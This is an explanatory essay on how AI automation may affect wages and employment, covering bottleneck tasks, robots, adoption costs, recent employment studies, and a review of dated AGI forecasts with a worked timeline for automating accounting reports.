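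Radiology has reached the first stage. An article on Econlib cites research in which algorithms read chest X-rays better than radiologists, even for uncommon diseases. But reading the image doesn't determine the treatment, and radiologists still talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and decide whether an abnormality needs action.

Demand determines whether a bottleneck protects jobs as well as pay. Suppose a set of annual accounts takes 16 hours at $60 an hour and sells for $960. Machines then do 12 hours of that work for a total of $10, and competition brings the price down to $300. The accountant now earns $290 for four hours' work, or $72.50 an hour, and can finish four times as many sets. If customers buy four times as many, every accountant keeps her job at higher pay. If they buy only twice as many, half the accountants have no work, and their competition for clients will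 probably push down pay for the rest.

Restrepo applies the same idea to the whole economy. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, is work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more of what he calls supplementary work, which may include hospitality, live performance and crafts. He expects machines to take over all bottleneck work eventually, because more computing power adds most to growth there. People may keep some supplementary work, but the cost of the computing power that could replace them would still cap their pay.

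Whether wages and jobs change gradually or suddenly depends on whether hardware or software is the obstacle to automation. If chips are scarce, firms automate a task only when computing becomes cheap enough, so wages adjust gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as a model can do it. People with skills that machines still lack can then earn large premiums, but lose them suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated. Sudden changes look more likely for most office work, because machines can do an hour of expert work for 29 cents and chip prices are therefore not the main obstacle.

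Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call Restrepo's predictions striking, but those predictions describe a world that already has AGI and abundant computing power. His model can't predict how long a premium will last, because he assumes that machines learn to do every task and doesn't estimate when.

### Physical work

A robot needs a body as well as a chip, which raises its cost. Suppose a warehouse robot costs $100,000, works 4,000 hours a year for five years, and needs $2 an hour in maintenance and electricity. Its body would then cost $7 an hour. If its computing costs another $1 an hour, a chip with ten times the price-performance would lower the total hourly cost from $8 to $7.10.

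Faster chips also do little to speed up physical work. If a robot takes half a second to compute how to pick up a box and ten seconds to move it, an infinitely fast chip saves less than 5% of the time. Moving the arm faster requires stronger motors and makes accidents more dangerous. Waiting for paint to dry or concrete to set takes just as long with a faster chip.

Most robots at work do repetitive jobs in places that people have arranged for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and that a new AI model for directing the fleet would cut the robots' travel time by 10%. That improvement is much smaller than the gains in writing speed from specialised chips.

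Humanoid robots were only starting to do paid work. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. That is about one part every 50 seconds, on a task with a fixed layout. This work shows that such robots can do a factory job for months, but not that they could repair a roof or work in a stranger's kitchen.

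In 2026 AI was creating physical work for people. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 between January and October, after cutting jobs in 2025. Spending on data centre construction had nearly doubled in a year, to an annual rate of $105 billion. But these jobs depend on the building boom, so the kind of legal limit on data centres that Smith favours might protect office workers' wages while putting construction workers out of work.

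Physical work is somewhat protected from faster chips, but pay for it may still fall. If accountants lose their jobs and retrain as electricians, electricians will face more competition long before robots can rewire a house.

### Why adoption lags behind capability

Many tasks that machines can do are not worth automating. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT studied tasks that computer vision (software that interprets images) could do. They estimated what it would cost to build and run a system for each task and compared that with the wages it would save. The tasks that would have been cheaper to automate accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all the tasks they studied.

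Svanberg and colleagues use the example of a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients:

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

A custom vision system would cost far more than that. If it cost $100,000 a year, seven bakeries would have to share it to break even. The study found that automation would spread faster if prices fell quickly or if one company sold the same system to many firms.

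Language models have removed much of this obstacle, because one model can do many tasks for many customers without a custom system for each. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to office work in 2026. But firms still have to connect the model to their files, decide who checks its output and reorganise the work around it.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect heavily. By late 2024, 43% had employers who encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% had employers who banned it. About 41% of workers used chatbots where the employer had no policy, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged their use and provided its own tools and training.

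The time workers saved by using chatbots did not automatically lead to job losses. Nearly one in five users saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some of these were new tasks that AI had created, such as checking its output. To save wages, an employer has to combine the hours saved by different workers into whole jobs it can cut, for instance by not replacing someone who leaves.

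Some employers may be slow to replace people with cheaper machines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs thinks a wave of AI layoffs has only been delayed and expects another year of little hiring or firing. Sceptics told him that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

### What has happened to employment so far

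*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest recent study, finds no general loss of jobs to AI, but a growing gap for young workers. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could do or speed up.

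Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers' jobs in exposed occupations disappeared. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and it was largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

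German figures show a similar pattern. The ifo Institute compared 140 occupations and found that in the most exposed, which include accountants and software developers, the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 fell 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from 279,000 to 239,000. The 2026 number was about 34,000 lower than the institute would otherwise have expected, according to Infostart's *Gazdaságkutató* (2026). Yet total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%, while it fell by 6.4% in the least exposed, which include cleaners and construction workers.

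Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (*Generative AI*, 2026) found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. Even if AI caused the fall in hiring, it had not noticeably reduced total employment at the firms that used it heavily.

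### Studies that find little effect

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish government records up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. They also found that firms' adoption of AI did not explain the fall in jobs for young workers.

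This is strong evidence about people who already had jobs, but the Stanford gap is mostly about people firms never hired. Comparing firms can also miss part of the effect if those that don't yet use AI stop hiring too because they expect to need fewer juniors. The Danish records also end before agents could do much professional work.

The EU agency Eurofound studied all 27 member states from 2011 to 2025 and found no disproportionate effect of AI on young people. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the share of newly hired young people entering occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell by 11% for people under 30 (from 17.9% to 15.9%) and by 13% for those aged 30 to 49 (from 10.2% to 8.9%).

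Eurofound's young group covers ages 15 to 29, which could hide a fall among people in their early twenties. Its figures also average over countries where firms adopted AI at very different speeds. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the American gap exists everywhere.

The evidence on pay is harder to interpret because studies disagree. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with high AI use, and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change in employment but not in base pay.

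Part of the difference could come from age, because hiring fewer 22-year-olds barely changes an occupation's total employment. But Edlich and Slok's largest effect, 24.3%, is among service workers, and they find no significant effect among top earners. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal could explain some of the result.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

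Several other things changed at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the Stanford result to higher interest rates, while other critics pointed to overhiring at technology companies or to remote work. Interest rates are a serious alternative explanation, because software companies rely on investors' money and employ many young people in occupations exposed to AI.

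Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjusted for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

The three economists also found weaknesses in their own results. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge graduates learn from books. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The economists therefore call their results early indicators and do not claim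 that AI caused the gap.

Comparisons over long periods are more vulnerable to this problem. In *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer found that American employment in occupations at high risk of replacement by AI fell by more than 4% between 2019 and 2025, while employment in low-risk occupations rose by 13%. They adjusted for differences between industries, but the period starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, which affected electricians and graphic designers very differently.

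Estimates based on a past trend are weaker still. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. The gap disappears if the natural growth rate after 2019 was just 0.7 percentage points a year lower than before. The researchers who made the estimate also mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

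A weak job market hurts newcomers whatever the cause, because they need to be hired, while older workers only need to keep their jobs. Infokava reports that American unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, but that 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

Casselman points out that even if AI is reducing hiring, firms may be replacing workers, waiting to see where the tools are useful, or cutting other costs to pay for tokens and chips. If they are only waiting, hiring should recover once they have decided. If they are replacing workers, the gap should keep widening and reach older workers as models learn more of their tasks. So far it has widened among the young, as we would expect if firms were replacing workers, but it has not reached older workers.

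## Put dates on the forecast and test them against past ones

Forecasters have put dates on this argument for almost thirty years, and some of those dates have already passed. The oldest methods rely almost entirely on the price of chips. Later ones add spending, software and tests of what models can do, and some of the newest barely depend on chips.

### When a cheap computer matches a brain

In 1998 Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^14 calculations a second, and he expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029.

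Moravec was right about the hardware, since a gaming card from the early 2020s does about 10^14 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's hardware date was too early, because $1,000 still buys only about a hundredth of the computing power he expected. Yet his date for intelligence looks more plausible in late 2026 than it did for most of the years since he proposed it, so the accuracy of a hardware forecast evidently doesn't determine how accurate the intelligence forecast will be.

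AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) turned the method into a formula:

years = log(H / C) / log(R)

H is the computing power per dollar at which a machine costs no more than a person, C is the computing power a dollar buys now, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. At $100 an hour, running the equivalent of a person nonstop for three years costs about $2.6 million. Dividing the brain's estimated 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s by that amount gives an H of 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. In 2017, C was 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, and R was between 1.16 and 1.78. The extreme values put the date when C reaches H anywhere from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that this date had already passed, 45% that it would come by 2040 and 25% that it would come later.

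An H100 at $26,000 provides 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, well inside the range for H. By this measure, hardware at human cost has probably arrived, but the best agent still fails most freelance projects. Agents that can complete most of them may turn out to arrive only a few years after the hardware, which would be surprisingly close for a formula that leaves out software. One possible reason is that cheap chips also made it affordable to train the software.

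The same kind of sum can produce a very late date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) calculated that performance per dollar had improved 2.1 times in about three years, from Nvidia's A100 to the H100. Fifteen more years at that rate would bring a 38-fold improvement, but the paper estimated that machines needed to become more than 100,000 times as cost-effective to match people. Chips have since improved faster, but the paper's bigger mistake was overestimating the gap. On GDPval, GLM 5.2 costs 29 cents for work that takes an expert an hour, before checking and failed attempts, so the gap for those tasks had closed by 2026.

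The paper multiplied the chances of ten steps to get its final probability. Ten steps with a 60% chance each have a joint chance of only 0.6%, even if every estimate looks generous. The method works only if each chance is estimated assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and the remaining steps are usually more likely once several have succeeded.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used several reference points, or anchors, for the computing power needed to train human-level software. One is a human lifetime. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 30 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Another is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Most of her other anchors fell between these and used neural networks of roughly the brain's size. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount:

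affordable training = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives 2052 as the method's median date and 2040 as Cotra's revised median from 2022.

The lifetime anchor was too low. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty lifetimes, and it could not do an accountant's job. But the assumption that did most to make the forecast late was about algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. She also assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every two and a half years, or grow 32% a year, compared with the recent 49%. Over ten years, the two errors have very different effects:

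chips: (1.49 / 1.32)^10 ≈ 3 times too low

algorithms: 2^15 / 2^4 ≈ 2,000 times too low

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, disagreed about why she chose such a low number. One suspected social pressure, and thought that if she had chosen a higher number, she would have changed other inputs to keep the date respectable. Another replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little choice. The first pointed out that her 2022 revision had moved the date earlier through about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't settle this, but a forecaster can at least publish the dates that other reasonable inputs would give, so that readers can see how much depended on each choice.

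### Models that add spending and automated research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach in 2023. In his model, investors spend more on chips as AI becomes useful, and AI takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. His main inputs are the computing power needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work, and how much less is needed for one that can do a fifth of it. Under his best-guess settings, full automation arrives in the early 2040s, about three years after AI can do the first fifth. AI has begun to speed up AI research sooner than that schedule implies, but too little of the sequence has happened to score the forecast as a whole.

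In the compute forecast he wrote for AI 2027 in April 2025, Romeo Dean assumed that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as many. Together these would take the world's stock from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million, slightly more than the 18 million Dean expected. The total will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026 if sales grow 2.5-fold that year, compared with the 40 million he expected.

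In the scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, mostly on an inference chip of its own design. The imagined chip has 200 times an H100's memory bandwidth and costs $600,000. Dean worked out two extreme ways to run a model with 10 trillion half-byte weights on a thousand of them:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
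|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per model, 440 requests each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Ten chips per model, 10 requests each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The fast copies run 30 times as fast, but the chips produce only a fifteenth as much in total.

Dean's final numbers for the end of 2027 are inconsistent. The summary gives a million AI copies running at 50 times human speed (500 words a second), which would match the thinking of 50 million people. The detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed on the same scale, which would match only about 19 million people. Anyone quoting the forecast should say which pair of figures they are using.

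Specialised chips have already passed those serial speeds: by August 2026, OpenAI was offering selected customers 750 tokens a second. The effect on research took longer to appear. According to a comparison quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted by then, and AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction. Revenue later overtook the prediction. The accuracy of the chip forecast was therefore little guide to whether the rest of the scenario was on schedule.

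### Extrapolating task length

Another method ignores chips and extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can manage:

months = doubling time × log2(target length / present length)

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, expected the horizon at 80% reliability to reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026, and in October thought this was on track. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate to between four and four and a half. Starting from 6 hours in December 2026:

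| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |

The table leaves out two problems that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call "huge weaknesses" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, or whether any length would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of task length will come faster than the last. The three forecasters now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. They track uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Going from an uplift of 1.5 to 5 therefore takes three doublings, from 0.5 to 4.

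Neither version applies directly to bookkeeping, since both trends are based mainly on software work. They also can't be used to predict what would happen if chips stopped improving, because the past trend already includes whatever chips contributed.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked AI researchers for dates in four surveys. These are the years by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people:

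| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the figures for 2024, which come from 1,580 researchers. Probably few of these researchers worked at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences Grace's team recruits from. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

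The gap of more than 50 years between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations is hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment, but the survey's question excluded adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect the wording, which had a large effect elsewhere. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

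Even the earlier dates look far too late for some milestones. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. He says AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Survey answers can shift by 17 years depending on the wording, and they appear to have been 28 years too late on this milestone, so they are weak evidence for any particular date. They are more useful for showing how quickly expert opinion has changed.

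### The forecasts of November 2026

The most discussed new forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group that published AI 2027. It starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

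They then estimated when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in models' skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
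| Speed-ups that AI company staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |

The update's forecasters also ran a simple model by Davidson, which points to 2027 if AI can keep accelerating its own development through software alone. They all now think such AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

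The methods agree partly because they share evidence. Several rely on METR's estimate or on what staff at one or two companies report about their own productivity. When an event is this far from what a model predicted, the model may be wrong in ways that filtering its runs cannot fix. The group's dates have also moved both earlier and later within a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that at the end of December 2025 the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034.

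Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects somewhat slower progress. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if it had not nearly arrived by the end of 2028. His reasons are that past measurements are noisy and that a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a long way.

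Forecasts of the economic effect are much more cautious. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a team that included Ezra Karger surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and the public. If AI progress to 2030 were moderate, every group expected annual economic growth to rise by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even if progress were rapid, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

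### Who was wrong, and in which direction

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
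|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

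Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to the older trend. He also misread gains in low percentage scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and an equivalent gain from 10% would reach 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

The record covers only 18 months, and most of these measures are of mathematics and code, where programs can check answers and training works best. The forecasters' errors are also connected, because one burst of progress made nearly all the forecasters wrong at once. Todd's results therefore justify an earlier date for similar work more than for jobs where programs can't check the answers.

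Forecasts about employment, by contrast, have often predicted change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led to more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who did nothing but read them. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Hanania likewise writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement have been right, but the growth and job losses have yet to appear. Moving every date earlier because the capability forecasts were too slow would therefore be a mistake.

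### What slower chips would change

A forecaster can isolate the effect of hardware by rerunning each method with chips that improve more slowly. Below, "half" means half the growth on a logarithmic scale, so 49% a year becomes 22%.

| Method and result | Chips on trend | Half | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-level hardware, if chips are still 10 times too expensive | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | Never |
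| A 1,000-fold gain in effective computing | 3.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.3 years |
| AI 2027's H100-equivalents by December 2027 | 93 million | 60 million | 40 million |

The second row follows Cotra and Davidson in multiplying price-performance, spending and better algorithms:

1.49 × 1.68 × 3 ≈ 7.5 times a year

Without better chips, the combined gain would be about 5-fold a year, and the 1,000-fold gain would arrive only ten months later. That rate includes a threefold annual gain from algorithms, which Gundlach and colleagues found after removing hardware's contribution to falling prices. Their 90% interval for the algorithmic gain runs from about 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. At the low end, the lack of better chips would cause a delay of more than two years.

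These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but researchers test algorithms on chips, so slower growth in computing could slow that progress too. If total computing grew only 1.68-fold a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the 1,000-fold gain would take about six years, a delay of more than two and a half years. How much hardware matters therefore depends mostly on how much software progress relies on it.

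Researchers seem to think the falling cost of computing matters a great deal. In the preprint of their survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents thought halving the fall in the cost of computing over the previous decade would have slowed AI more than halving any of the other inputs, which included research effort, data, funding and algorithmic progress. This judgement can't be tested, and it comes from before AI did much of the research. But it is a good reason to treat the ten-month delay as a minimum.

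### Three dates for one kind of work

The monthly profit and loss report shows how to build a dated forecast. An accountant with AI tools produces it for $139. An agent's attempt and her half-hour check cost $36, and in the earlier example she accepts 60% of attempts. Three events need separate definitions:

- As well: accountants accept 95% of the agent's reports.
- More cheaply at scale: the agent's report costs half as much as the accountant's, including checks, failures and missed errors, and any small American company can buy the service.
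- Employment: Americans spend 20% fewer paid hours on these reports than they do now.

The first date depends on how fast acceptance improves. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are easier to project than percentages because they have no ceiling. An increase in acceptance from 60% to 95% raises the odds from 1.5 to 19, almost 13-fold.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, estimate a slow pace of improvement. They had experienced workers judge models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, so the odds of success grew about 1.4-fold a year. They project that by 2030 models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time, with work that is only just good enough.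 Progress on the Remote Labor Index was much faster, as the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months and the odds grew about 21-fold a year.

years = log(19 / 1.5) / log(yearly growth in the odds)

The slow pace gives early 2034, a wait of about 7.2 years, and the fast pace gives October 2027, a wait of about 10 months. The geometric mean of the two waits is about 2.4 years, which gives spring 2029 and means the odds grow 2.8-fold a year.

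The second date needs a lower acceptance rate, because the accountant can redo the failures herself. If a is the share she accepts:

$36 + (1 − a) × $139 + a × $10 = $69.50, so a ≈ 82%

At the middle pace, acceptance reaches the required 82% in about 13 months. Software companies then need time, perhaps a year, to connect the agent to their customers' records. A shortage of chips is unlikely to delay this. If five million companies each wanted 12 reports a year, attempting each report once would use 66 trillion tokens, about three and a half days of OpenAI's estimated output in October 2025. Even if tokens were free, the required acceptance rate would fall only to 77%, bringing the date forward by about three months.

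For the third date, the forecaster has to count hours. The accountant with AI tools spends 2.3 hours on a report. With the agent, she spends half an hour checking each report and redoes 18% of them, so she averages 0.9 hours per report. Total hours would therefore fall by 20% if about a third of companies switched to the agent. If cheaper reports led companies to order 30% more of them, 64% would have to switch.

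The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using agents was still in single digits in nearly every department. If adoption starts at 5% and the odds double every year, it reaches a third in a little over three years and 64% in about five. Four years is a reasonable middle value.

Adding up the earliest value for every stage, and then the latest, would exaggerate the range, because all the stages are unlikely to be fast or slow together. A better method is to give each stage a distribution, draw a value from each thousands of times, and add the draws. Here the pace of improvement varies as above, the year for connecting software could be half or twice as long, and so could the four years of adoption. The results are roughly:

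| Event | Middle date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| As well | 2029 | 2027 to 2034 |
| More cheaply at scale | 2029 | 2028 to 2031 |
| 20% fall in paid hours | 2033 | 2030 to 2038 |

Each draw should use the same pace of improvement for all three dates, because they depend on the same models. The dates also depend on the starting point. If accountants who use AI held the agent to their own standard and accepted only 30% of its reports today, the first two dates would come about 14 months later at the middle pace.

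The last row also assumes that hours eventually fall. Demand could grow enough to prevent this, as it did for radiologists, or the law could require an accountant to do more of the work. If there is a 30% chance that hours never fall, the year by which a fall is more likely than not moves from 2033 to 2035.

The change would probably appear first in hiring. If 15% of the people who prepare these reports leave each year and employers replace none of them, hours can fall by 20% in about 16 months without any layoffs.
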